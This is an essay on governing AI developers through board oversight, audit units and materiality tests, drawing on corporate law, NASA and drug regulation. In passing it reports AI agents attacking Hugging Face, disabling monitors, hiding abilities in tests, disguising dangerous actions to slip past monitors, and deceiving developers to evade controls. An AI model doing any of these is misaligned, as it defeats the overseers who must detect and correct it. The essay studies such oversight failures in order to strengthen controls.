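*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, formally models the worry about candour. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the directors can also use that information to interfere.

In a simplified version of the model, let *A* be the value of the advice to the chief executive, *B* the value of staying in control, and *q* the increase in the chance of losing control once the board is informed. The chief executive shares the information only if:

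*A* > *qB*

Suppose the board's advice is worth 10 to the chief executive and control is worth 40. If sharing information with a friendly board raises the chance of losing control by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 8, so the chief executive shares it. A stricter board might raise that chance by 50 points, for an expected loss of 20, so the chief executive stays quiet. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board, which is less likely to step in but knows what is going on.

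Adams and Ferreira also consider companies with two boards, as in Germany, where a supervisory board oversees a separate management board. Their analysis suggests that greater independence has much smaller drawbacks when different people advise and monitor, because an executive can then ask for advice without informing the monitor. An AI developer could copy this by leaving some safety staff among the researchers as advisers and having auditors do the monitoring. But this protects candour only if what researchers tell the advisers doesn't automatically reach the auditors, which means the board won't hear some of it.

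In the INSEAD data on board papers, more independent boards got fuller risk reports, which seems to contradict Adams and Ferreira's model. The model could still be right, because a chief executive can send longer reports and still have fewer frank conversations. But the data suggest that independent directors can get at least the written part of what they need by insisting on it.

Aviation gives a better reason to doubt that separation itself makes people guarded. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American pilots, invited them to report their own near misses. Many were wary, because the same agency could suspend their licences. NASA, a separate agency with no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976, and the scheme has since received well over a million.

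An audit unit could adopt only part of this. It could promise not to name employees who report their own mistakes, but a finding that delays a launch hurts the whole team even if the report names nobody.

### The board suite

In *Captured Boards* (2017), Nili and Kastiel revived something close to Goldberg's idea, a "board suite" that would give independent directors their own support, as the executive suite does for managers. They justify it by what they call informational capture. LexBlog's *How independent are independent directors* (2017) explains the term as meaning that directors can meet every formal test of independence and still depend on management for what they know.

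Boards were not necessarily well informed before the auditors arrived, since colleagues can be very open with one another while telling the directors almost nothing. DeMott, though doubtful about the remedy, describes critics of the 1970s who thought that a company's structure gave employees reasons to keep embarrassing facts from the board. DeMott adds that not knowing about employees' illegal acts might even have given directors a defence when shareholders sued.

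A larger staff does less to address the worry about candour. It can read more documents and ask better questions, but it can't read what researchers have stopped writing down. DeMott similarly argues that outside auditors' independence does not help the board learn what management hides from the auditors.

### How much candour a unit can afford to lose

The disagreement is easier to follow with numbers. As before, the chance that the board hears about a problem is *c* × *r*, the chance that a team sees it times the chance that the team passes it on. An embedded team, which works among the researchers and answers to management, should have a high *c* and a lower *r*. The figures below are invented:

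| Arrangement | Problems the team sees | Share it passes on | Problems that reach the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Separate unit, open colleagues | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Separate unit, guarded colleagues | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The separate unit sees far fewer problems than the embedded team but still informs the board better, as long as colleagues keep talking to it. If they become guarded and the unit sees less than about 36% of problems (32% divided by 90%), the board is worse informed than before. A unit that starts by seeing 50% can therefore lose a little more than a quarter of what it sees before the company would have done better to keep the team embedded.

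A separate unit might pass on less than 90% of the problems it sees, since the auditors in Norman and colleagues' experiment softened high ratings meant for the audit committee. If the unit passed on 70%, it would have to see about 46% of all problems to match the embedded team, and even a small loss of trust could leave it seeing fewer than that.

The embedded team could also improve. If it passed on 60% of the problems it saw, 48% of all problems would reach the board, more than would through the separate unit even if colleagues were open with it. A company might achieve this without moving anybody, for example by sending the testers' own comments to the directors unedited, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did for some decisions. It is therefore worth finding out how much the embedded team passes on before reorganising.

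The table in the example counts only problems that reach the board. An embedded team may fix many others on the spot without telling any director, and those might go unfixed if the company moved the team away. This is probably the best argument for keeping safety staff close to the work.

### Oversight and initiative

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, addresses the worry that managers will become passive. In the paper's model, formal authority is the right to decide. But a boss who doesn't know enough to choose will usually accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority.

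Let *E* be the chance that the boss learns enough to choose, and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. Each can raise their own chance by working harder. The subordinate gains *b* if their preferred proposal goes ahead, but their work affects the outcome only when the boss is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If *g*(*e*) is the cost of the subordinate's effort, they work until the cost of a little more effort equals the expected gain from it:

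*g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*

The right-hand side shrinks as *E* grows. The better informed the boss is, the less the subordinate bothers to find out.

For example, suppose that a board and a research manager are both looking for a way to make a model safe, and that the search is hard enough that *e* = 0.8 × (1 − *E*), where *E* is the board's chance of finding a good answer by itself and *e* is the manager's. If the board has a 10% chance, the manager has a 72% chance, and the chance that at least one of them finds an answer is about 75%. If the board works much harder at oversight and raises its chance to 50%, the manager's chance falls to 40% and the combined chance falls slightly, to 70%.

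How much initiative managers lose depends on the board's power to overrule them. Internal auditors don't choose safeguards, so a manager can lose an argument with them and still run the project. Managers keep most of their freedom when auditors check whether the team ran the tests it promised, but not when auditors propose a different training method. Managers still lose some initiative because auditors make the board better informed, but directors can limit this loss by leaving ordinary technical choices to management.

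In the model, a boss with too many subordinates to watch closely interferes less, which encourages them to take initiative. A part-time board with a small audit unit is in much the same position. A unit of five people probably could not watch a thousand researchers so closely that the researchers stop taking initiative.

The value of managers' initiative also depends on what they use it for. Aghion and Tirole assume that the boss and the subordinate may want different projects. If managers mainly use their initiative to find reasons why a model is ready, the company loses little when they show less of it.

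### Two accounts of the same model

A board that hears two accounts is not obviously worse off than one that hears only one. If an auditor had checked the GPT-4 approvals before Helen Toner did, the auditor would apparently have contradicted Sam Altman. Critics dislike this kind of disagreement, but it would have been useful in that case.

Disagreements are a greater burden on the board when they are technical. If the safety team and the auditors disagree about whether a model hid its abilities during a test, most directors can't settle the question by reading a document. Better coordination would at least prevent arguments that arise because the two teams tested different versions of a model or used the same word differently. Schuett describes a Combined Assurance Framework for coordinating the people inside and outside the company who give the board assurance. A company could go further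 and have both teams write a single paper stating the facts they agree on and the point they dispute.

The auditors and the safety team can also agree too easily. If they negotiate every sentence before the board sees it, the directors may get a single account and not know that the two teams ever disagreed.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers suspected damage and tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. According to the report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), one engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision wrong but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

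In the example's terms, NASA's engineers had a high *c* and a low *r*. They were close enough to the work to suspect the right problem, but their suspicion did not get far enough up the hierarchy.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up its Independent Technical Authority by early 2005. Named engineers, called warrant holders, got the final say over technical requirements in their fields and answered to NASA's chief engineer instead of the shuttle programme.

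In *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT examined the new arrangement, partly by simulating how it might develop. In the simulations, the authority tended either to stay effective and hold risk down or to lose its effectiveness, after which risk climbed. This resembles the worry about guarded colleagues, because people give better information to an authority they respect, which helps it earn more respect, while an authority they avoid becomes steadily less useful.

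NASA did not keep the original design long enough to find out which would happen. Michael Griffin, who became its administrator in April 2005, replaced it with a more distributed system, which NASA wrote into its project rules in 2007. The new system relied on engineering, safety and medical staff based at NASA's field centres. A chief engineer could work alongside a project every day, but the project did not control funding for the engineer's position, and the engineer could take an objection to headquarters through a separate reporting chain.

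Supporters of the objection that a separate unit divides the firm can fairly cite NASA's redesign, which moved the checkers closer to the builders. But NASA kept independent funding and a separate reporting line, both of which Rocha had lacked. The redesign also returned more responsibility to the directors of the field centres, so it may have been partly about who held power inside NASA. Only one shuttle flew under the original authority, too few to show whether engineers had stopped confiding in the warrant holders.

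Some evidence suggests that people spoke up under the later system. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching *Discovery* until engineers had dealt with another foam hazard. This time the warning reached the person who made the decision, Griffin, who overruled it. The shuttle returned safely in July, though that doesn't prove he was right. NASA also gave dissenting engineers a formal procedure for taking an objection upward.

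NASA has no board of directors, and its technical authorities approve requirements, which internal auditors would not do. The lesson that carries over to AI developers is that embedded staff's willingness to pass on bad news may depend more on who pays them and whom they can call than on where they sit.

### Quality units at drug makers

Drug companies have worked under a much sharper division for decades. American rules from 1978 require every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject finished drugs, ingredients and packaging. The unit also reviews production records and makes sure that any errors are investigated. The production manager can't ship a batch that the unit has rejected. In the European Union, a named expert called a Qualified Person must certify each batch before sale.

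Drug makers routinely operate with one group that makes the product and a separate quality unit that can refuse it, so this division doesn't stop a company from functioning. Quality units usually answer to management, however, so most lack the independence of a unit that reports to the board. The rules also require every drug maker to have a quality unit, so there are no similar companies without one to compare them with.

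Drug manufacturers are familiar with the risk that the people who make a product will leave its quality to someone else. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on quality systems says that testing alone cannot ensure quality and that manufacturers should build it into the product. Production staff also remain accountable for their own work, because batch records must identify who carried out each significant step and who supervised or checked it. An AI developer could similarly have the people who train a model sign a statement of which safety checks they did before the auditors arrive.

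Quality units still fail often, even though they have the legal power to reject a batch. For years, one of the most common observations by American drug inspectors has been that a company had not written down its quality unit's procedures or did not follow them fully. This suggests that many units are weak or careless, but it isn't evidence that they divide their companies.

The comparison with AI is least reliable where auditors depend on staff being candid. A quality unit can take tablets from a batch and test them against a written specification, even if the production team objects. AI auditors can also pull logs and rerun tests, but many early signs of trouble are odd observations that a researcher has to choose to mention, like the messages between agents at OpenAI. A company would therefore lose less by giving a separate unit the checks that rely on records than the ones that depend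 on conversation.

### OpenAI moves safety under research

In July 2026 OpenAI combined safety with research rather than separating them. It put its safety department under Mia Glaese, whose job grew to cover both, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Johannes Heidecke, who had held senior safety roles, was leaving the company, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

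Chen's reason is good but incomplete. Safety staff who join a project at the start can change how it trains a model, while those who join shortly before launch can often only object. In the example's terms, the merger should raise *c*. It would not obviously raise *r* and may lower it, because the executive who hears the safety team's objections is now also responsible for the research that those objections would slow down.

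What happened next is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly said it was streamlining ahead of a stock-market listing.

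OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides describe a similar division of the work by subject, so they may disagree mainly about whether the result is still a team. OpenAI also kept the post of head of preparedness in the July reorganisation, according to Yeniçağ.

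Constantin's own criticism is that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but one executive overseeing several departments can miss a connection that people working together every day would notice, such as the one between hacking skill and misaligned behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Embedding safety staff by subject can therefore also create divisions between specialisms.

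The attack is poor evidence for or against the reorganisation. OpenAI's staff missed the warnings of May and June before the safety department moved, so the merger can't have caused that failure, but the older structure didn't prevent it. To judge the change, a board would want to know how many safety concerns reached its committee in the months before and after July. OpenAI has not published those figures.

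### Keeping embedded staff and adding a small check

A company can have both an embedded team and a separate unit, and the Three Lines Model assumes that it will. An AI developer could leave its safety testers in the research division, where they can change a model early, and add a few auditors who report to the board.

The auditors would gain the most by reviewing what the embedded team already knows. In the example, that team sees 80 of 100 problems and passes on 32, so 48 stop with the team or its managers. Auditors could find some of these by reading test notes and asking what happened to each concern, which takes much less technical skill than discovering the problems themselves. If they reported a quarter of the 48, the board would learn of 44 problems in total. That is almost as many as it would learn of with a full separate unit and open colleagues, and the testers could stay with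 the researchers.

This design can also withstand some loss of candour. If the researchers became more guarded and the embedded team saw only 60 problems, it would report 24 and leave 36 unreported. The auditors would find nine of those, bringing the total to 33, slightly more than the embedded team managed alone. The board would be worse off only if the embedded team saw fewer than about 58 problems.

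But staff who know that auditors read their notes may write fewer of them. It is harder for staff to avoid creating the records that computers produce automatically, such as logs of which tests ran and when a model's safeguards were off. The auditors could rely on these logs for routine checks and be more careful with how they use informal notes, for instance by agreeing not to quote a researcher's first guess about a strange result. They would still need to be able to report a serious danger wherever they found it.

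A second measure, suggested by NASA's later design, is to change who controls the careers of a few embedded staff. A tester could work with the researchers every day while someone outside the research division decided the tester's pay and promotion. At OpenAI, the safety engineers could stay in Glaese's organisation, but dismissing the most senior ones could require approval from the board's safety committee. This would make it safer for them to pass on bad news.

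How auditors treat the people they audit also matters. Schuett cites research by Stoel and colleagues that found the quality of information technology audits depends on the auditors' relationship with the people they audit as well as on technical competence. DeMott quotes an accountant, William Gladstone, who thought managers were more likely to listen to an auditor who was generally positive than to one who was always adversarial. But an auditor who wants to be liked is easier for managers to win over, so a board might prefer auditors who help managers fix problems but still insist on reporting them.

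A board could also measure whether its new unit was making researchers guarded. Before the auditors start, it could record how many odd results researchers report per training run each month, and then track that rate for a year. A fall might mean that researchers had become more guarded or that the models had improved. To find out which, the company could plant a few known flaws in its test environments and see how many of them researchers reported.

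## When a finding counts as material

Auditors at an AI developer would find many faults, most of them minor. A misfiled test log and a monitor that misses cyberattacks can both fall short of a written standard, but only the monitor deserves much of a board's time. Accountants and judges have spent decades developing tests to tell important facts from trivial ones. They developed these tests with investors in mind, so the tests need some adapting for safety.

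Suppose a developer's AI agents take 20 dangerous actions a month, such as using a password without permission. Management reports that its monitors miss 1% of these actions, but auditors test the monitors and find that they miss 8%. Management replies that the gap is only seven percentage points and that the monitors still catch more than nine in ten. Whether the gap is material depends on who reads the report and what they have to decide.

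### The reasonable investor

The test of materiality in American securities law comes from a takeover dispute. In 1969 National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC Industries, offered TSC's other shareholders its own securities in exchange for the rest. The two companies recommended the deal in a proxy statement, a document that asks shareholders for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence over TSC and the value of the offer.

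Much of the argument about value was over the premium, the amount by which the offer for TSC's ordinary shares exceeded their market price. The statement's figures implied a premium of 22%. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrants traded at $5.25, but an investment bank had valued them at about $3.50. An appeals court calculated that the premium fell to 2% if the bank's figure was used.

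In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact left out of a proxy statement is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would seem important to a reasonable shareholder choosing how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information, but it need not change the vote. The appeals court had ruled the omissions material because shareholders "might" consider them important. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low and sent the case back. It worried that companies afraid of lawsuits over minor omissions would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It also wanted doubts resolved in shareholders' favour, partly because management controls what the proxy statement contains.

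Most of this reasoning suits safety reports. Management writes those too, and directors already receive thousands of pages, so they can also be overwhelmed by too much information. The test also makes importance depend on the reader's decision instead of the writer's opinion.

But whether a safety finding is material shouldn't depend on whether it would matter to an investor. If a flaw let a model help someone poison a water supply, and nobody could ever trace the attack to the company, an investor who cared only about the share price could reasonably ignore the flaw. A board shouldn't ignore it, because the people who drink the water have no shares and no vote. An investor standard is explicitly at odds with OpenAI's agreements with two states, which forbid the company's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety issues.

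### Probability and magnitude

The *TSC* test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, then accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that talks are not material until the companies agree on the price and structure of the deal.

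The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on a balance between its probability and its magnitude. A merger can end a small company's existence, so even early talks can be material, although most probably fail. The same test should apply to a small chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, which can be material because the harm would be so large.

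Choi (2008), in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, points out that the Court never said how large probability times magnitude has to be. Jurors may also overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) describes a related mistake in lawsuits that follow disasters. Investors claim that a company understated the danger, and courts look at how far the share price fell on the day of the bad news. That fall is almost never a reasonable measure of how much the company's earlier statement had inflated the price. Judging an audit finding by the accident that followed would be the same error, so auditors should record how likely they think the harm is when they report the finding.

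Probabilities are also harder to estimate for AI than for mergers. The Court suggested looking for signs of a merger such as board resolutions and instructions to investment banks, but nobody has an equally good list of signs that a model will escape its developer's control. A later case, *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), helps a little. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright-Lines Materiality Test*, the Court rejected a drug maker's argument that reports of side effects were material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agents have disabled a monitor three times can't dismiss the incidents just because three is too few for a statistical test.

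### Why a small percentage can matter

Management's reply about seven percentage points resembles an old accounting habit. Many companies and auditors treated an error below 5% as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by an executive. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, objected in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), using the example of a company that overstates its profit by 4%. The staff accepted 5% as a first step in judging such an error, but said that relying on it alone had no basis in accounting literature or law.

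The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material. Several have close equivalents at an AI developer:

| In a company's accounts, a small error may | In a safety report, a small error may |
|---|---|
| Turn a loss into a profit | Move a model from the wrong side of a release limit to the right one |
| Mask a change in a trend | Hide that monitors catch less with each new model |
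| Affect compliance with regulations | Hide a breach of the safety framework |
| Increase managers' pay | Allow a launch that triggers a bonus |
| Conceal an unlawful transaction | Conceal an incident that the law requires the company to report |

A deliberate error is not automatically material, but the SEC's staff treat intent as evidence of materiality, because managers who adjust a number presumably think readers care about it. If a developer's limit allows monitors to miss 2.5% of dangerous actions, and an engineer drops a few unfavorable tests to bring the result from 2.6% down to 2.4%, the auditors should not dismiss the change because it is small.

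When the SEC's bulletin on materiality turned 25, experts including Lynn Turner, its architect, saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). Companies still find ways around it. Managers often argue that an error above 5% of earnings is immaterial, typically saying that earnings were unusually low that year, and the SEC tends to defer to them.

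The bulletin allows more leeway for an estimate than for something a company can measure exactly. That is reasonable when an accountant is estimating the cost of a lawsuit, but nearly every number in an AI safety report is an estimate, so management could easily abuse this leeway to excuse almost anything. The bulletin also does not address whether an event might matter to investors for non-financial reasons.

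### Deficiency, significant deficiency and material weakness

Auditors also have to grade faults in the controls that are there to prevent errors. Those who audit American listed companies use the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates them. It has three grades, shown here with invented examples from AI:

| Grade | Meaning in financial reporting | Possible equivalent at an AI developer | Who gets it in writing |
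|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time | Staff reviewed one alert a day late | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee reporting | Alerts often wait a week, though a second check covers most of the gap | Management and the audit committee |
| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material error will get through | Monitors miss enough dangerous actions to break a release limit | Management and the audit committee |

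Under the standard, the grade depends on what could get past the control, whether or not anything has. This is probably the most useful idea for safety in any of the tests. OpenAI was running hacking evaluations without its best monitor before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor who followed this rule could have reported this as a material weakness while the agents were still inside the test environment. The auditor would not have needed to quantify the danger, since the standard allows a judgement of "reasonable possibility" without a number.

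The standard also treats a missing control as a deficiency in design if the control is necessary to meet an objective. This answers an objection management could have made in that case, that no rule required a monitor there. The company would only need to have stated the objective, such as noticing when an agent leaves its test environment.

Management can point to a compensating control, another safeguard that covers the gap, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. The standard also treats some events as signs of a material weakness in themselves, such as fraud by senior management, however small, or a material error that the external auditor finds and the company's own controls would have missed. The second is closely parallel to an AI incident that the developer learns about from the victim.

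The standard is less helpful for judging the size of the harm. It notes that a company usually can't overstate an account by more than the recorded amount, but the harm from an AI accident has no such limit. The definition of the top grade also uses the word "material", so a board that adopts the three grades still has to define that word.

### A test based on decisions

A board can build a definition from these parts. It can keep the Supreme Court's focus on what a reasonable reader would do with the information, while treating directors and the public as the readers and counting harm to anyone. A finding is then material if it could change at least one of three decisions:

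- **Release:** whether to release a model, delay it or withdraw it.
- **Safeguard:** whether to add, repair or replace a protection.
- **Public statement:** whether to correct something the company has told the public or a regulator, or is about to.

In symbols, let *x* be the figure that management reports and *A* the range of figures that the audit evidence reasonably supports. Let *D* be the rule that turns a figure into a decision. The finding is material if:

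*D*(*a*) ≠ *D*(*x*) for some *a* in *A*

A finding is material if a figure that fits the evidence would lead to a different decision than management's figure, even if the auditors' best estimate would lead to the same decision.

"Could" sounds like the "might" that the Supreme Court rejected. Limiting *A* to figures with reasonable support removes most of the difference from the Court's standard, because an auditor can't make a finding material just by imagining that the monitors miss everything. A slightly lower bar also makes sense because the Court was setting a standard for lawsuits, and an unnecessary item in a board paper does much less damage than an unnecessary lawsuit.

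The test has to refer to a reasonable board, as *TSC* refers to a reasonable shareholder. If it referred to the actual board, no finding would be material when that board was determined to launch, because none would change its decision. Evidence that would have weighed heavily in a reasonable board's discussion is material even if the actual directors would have ignored it.

An error in a public statement must meet a further condition, or every misprint would be material. A wrong figure in a model's published safety report is material if the correct figure could lead a customer, a regulator or a member of the public to act differently. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Basic*, where it refused to treat a trivial fact as important merely because a company had denied it.

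Boards should choose *D* before anyone sees the results. A director who has said in advance that a 3% miss rate would delay a launch will find it harder to accept 8% later. If directors can't set a number, they can describe the kind of evidence that would make them wait. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's much improved ability to complete tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The concerns were material because they delayed a launch, though they came from OpenAI's own researchers rather than from auditors.

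### The monitoring example

Let *n* be the number of dangerous actions a month and *m* the share that the monitors miss. The number that nobody detects is:

*u* = *n* × *m*

With management's figure, *u* = 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a month, or one undetected action every five months. With the auditors' figure, *u* = 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 a month, or about 19 a year. Suppose the board will not release the agents if more than 0.5 dangerous actions a month go undetected. Management's result is below that limit and the auditors' is more than three times it, so the finding could change the release decision.

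The share of actions that the monitors catch has fallen from 99% to 92%, so the actions they miss have become eight times as common. Management is right that the drop is only seven percentage points, but the increase in missed actions matters more because the actions that the monitors catch do little harm.

The limit also determines how good the monitors have to be. With 20 dangerous actions a month, they can miss at most 0.5 ÷ 20 = 2.5%. If the auditors planted 100 dangerous actions and the monitors missed eight, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 3.5% to 15%. Even the low end gives 0.7 undetected actions a month, which is over the limit, so the auditors don't need to defend 8% exactly.

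The same gap could be immaterial to the release in other circumstances. If the agents took only five dangerous actions a month, an 8% miss rate would let through an average of 0.4 a month, which is within the company's limit. The finding might still affect a public statement if the company had told customers that it catches 99% of dangerous actions. It would also affect the release if the agents took more than about six dangerous actions a month, which could happen quickly if more people started using them.

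Management might offer a compensating control, such as staff who review a sample of the agents' work each week. The reviewers would have to catch about 69% of what the monitors miss to bring 1.6 undetected actions down to 0.5. A review that caught half would be worth having, but it would leave 0.8, so the finding would still be material.

### Small findings that add up

The effects of faults in a safety system often multiply. Suppose the auditors make two smaller findings instead: the monitors miss 2% of dangerous actions, not 1%, and the agents take 30 such actions a month, not 20. Alone, the first finding raises the number of undetected dangerous actions a month from 0.2 to 0.4, and the second raises it to 0.3. Neither figure breaks the limit, but the two findings together give 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, which does. Management could truthfully call each finding immaterial and still release agents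 that fail the board's test.

The SEC's bulletin requires accountants to consider each error separately and then all of them together. It does not let a company offset a material error with an opposite one. If a company overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount, its accounts are still wrong, even though the profit is correct. By the same reasoning, a better filter for questions about biological weapons at an AI developer would not make up for a weaker monitor on cyberattacks.

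Faults can also undermine safeguards that are supposed to back each other up. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only 1% get past both. If both rely on the same AI model, they may miss the same actions and let 10% through. A finding that the monitors share a model could therefore mean a tenfold increase in danger, even if it looks like an engineering detail. *AS 2201* likewise tells auditors to consider whether controls depend on one another.

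If auditors combined all their findings, they would again overwhelm the board with minor ones. A sensible compromise is to group findings that affect the same decision, as *AS 2201* groups those that affect the same account. The auditors could keep a running estimate of undetected actions and update it with every finding about monitoring, including old ones that management never fixed.

### Findings about the measuring method

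Sometimes auditors think management used a bad method to reach a number, but have no better number of their own. Management can easily dismiss such a finding, because a bad method may still produce the right answer.

Suppose management tested its monitors only on routine dangerous actions and found that they missed 1%. The auditors made half of their tests routine and half disguised, such as an agent splitting a theft into harmless-looking steps. The monitors missed 1% of the routine actions and 15% of the disguised ones, an average of 8%. Management objects that the auditors' average is too high because real agents rarely disguise what they do.

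That is a fair objection, and some arithmetic turns it into a question that evidence could settle. If *s* is the share of real dangerous actions that agents disguise, the true miss rate is:

*m* = 1% + 14% × *s*

The rate passes the 2.5% limit when *s*, the share of dangerous actions that agents disguise, is above about 11%. The board only needs to know whether anyone can show that the share is lower than that, not whether the auditors' mix of tests was realistic. If nobody can, the method is a material problem even though management measured its 1% correctly.

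The method can also distort other figures. A developer usually counts its agents' dangerous actions with the same monitors that miss some of them. If the monitors catch 19.8 actions a month and management believes they miss 1%, it will estimate a total of 20. If they really miss 8%, the total is about 21.5, and about 1.7 go undetected, rather than the 1.6 that management would get by applying 8% to its original total of 20. The correction is small in this case, but it would be large if the monitors missed half.

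### Missing evidence

Auditors may also have no result, because nobody ran the test or because management would not hand over the records. *AS 2201* requires auditors to decline to give an opinion or withdraw if their work is restricted. They also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors, and must test it directly.

The decision test treats a missing result as a wide range of possible results. If the auditors had time to plant only 25 dangerous actions and the monitors missed two, the miss rate would again be 8%, but the confidence interval would run from about 1% to 26%, which just includes management's figure. The auditors could then report only that nobody knows whether the monitors exceed the limit. That finding is material if the board has promised to release only agents that meet the limit.

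The board can calculate how many tests would be enough. If the true miss rate were 2.5%, the chance that the monitors would catch all of *k* planted actions is (1 − 0.025)<sup>*k*</sup>, which falls below 5% when *k* reaches 119. A clean result on 119 realistic tests would therefore be fairly good evidence that the monitors meet the limit. Twenty-five tests would be too few, because monitors that miss 2.5% of planted actions would catch all 25 more than half the time.

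A company can also have evidence and not publish it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This does not show that the models were unsafe. Internal auditors could check whether the assessments existed. The finding would concern a public commitment in either case, and would also concern the release if the assessments did not exist.

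### Unlikely catastrophes

Basic's balancing of probability against magnitude seems to break down when the probability is tiny and the harm is enormous. If experts put the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths per year is between 0.01 and 10, which is too wide a range to be much use to a board.

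It can do more by working backwards from the decision. Let *C* be the cost of fixing a gap and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. If the fix lowers the probability of the catastrophe by *p*, it is worth making when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose a fix would delay a launch at a cost of $100 million, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $200 billion, which is around the scale that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls severe. The fix is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than one in 2,000. The finding is material if the experts' estimates of that reduction fall on both sides of one in 2,000, because the decision then depends on who is right. If the estimates all fall on the same side, the experts don't have to agree on an exact figure.

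A large enough potential loss could make every finding material. A fix that takes an engineer an afternoon and costs $1,000 would be worth making even if it lowered the probability of the loss by only one in 200 million, but the engineer can make it without involving the board. The SEC's staff take a similar view of small errors in a company's books: failing to correct one is hardly ever reasonable if the correction costs little. For expensive fixes, the auditors should have to describe a plausible route from the gap to the catastrophe. Otherwise, a board could spend all its time on speculative disasters.

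### The thresholds that companies and lawmakers use

Most thresholds in safety frameworks and incident-reporting laws are too high to use as the definition of "material", though management may want to borrow one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, but "adequate" is a matter of judgement, with no numerical limit such as 0.5 undetected actions a month. An auditor can show fairly easily that a company skipped a required test, but will have trouble showing that a weak safeguard breaks the framework. A board could fix this by setting its own numerical limits for the most important safeguards.

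California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, in the law's sense, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
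- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

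Three of the four kinds require that someone has already been harmed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. OpenAI has since said that California should amend the law to expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). If OpenAI's auditors had used the legal threshold as their test of materiality, they would have had no reason to tell the board about the agents' messages in May, or even about the break-in.

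New York's RAISE Act will allow much less time. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says they must report whenever they reasonably believe that one has occurred. This threshold is better for safety than requiring certainty, because a developer can spend weeks establishing what its agents did. New York's financial regulator can write rules under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator may therefore be able to make the threshold more precise without a new vote.

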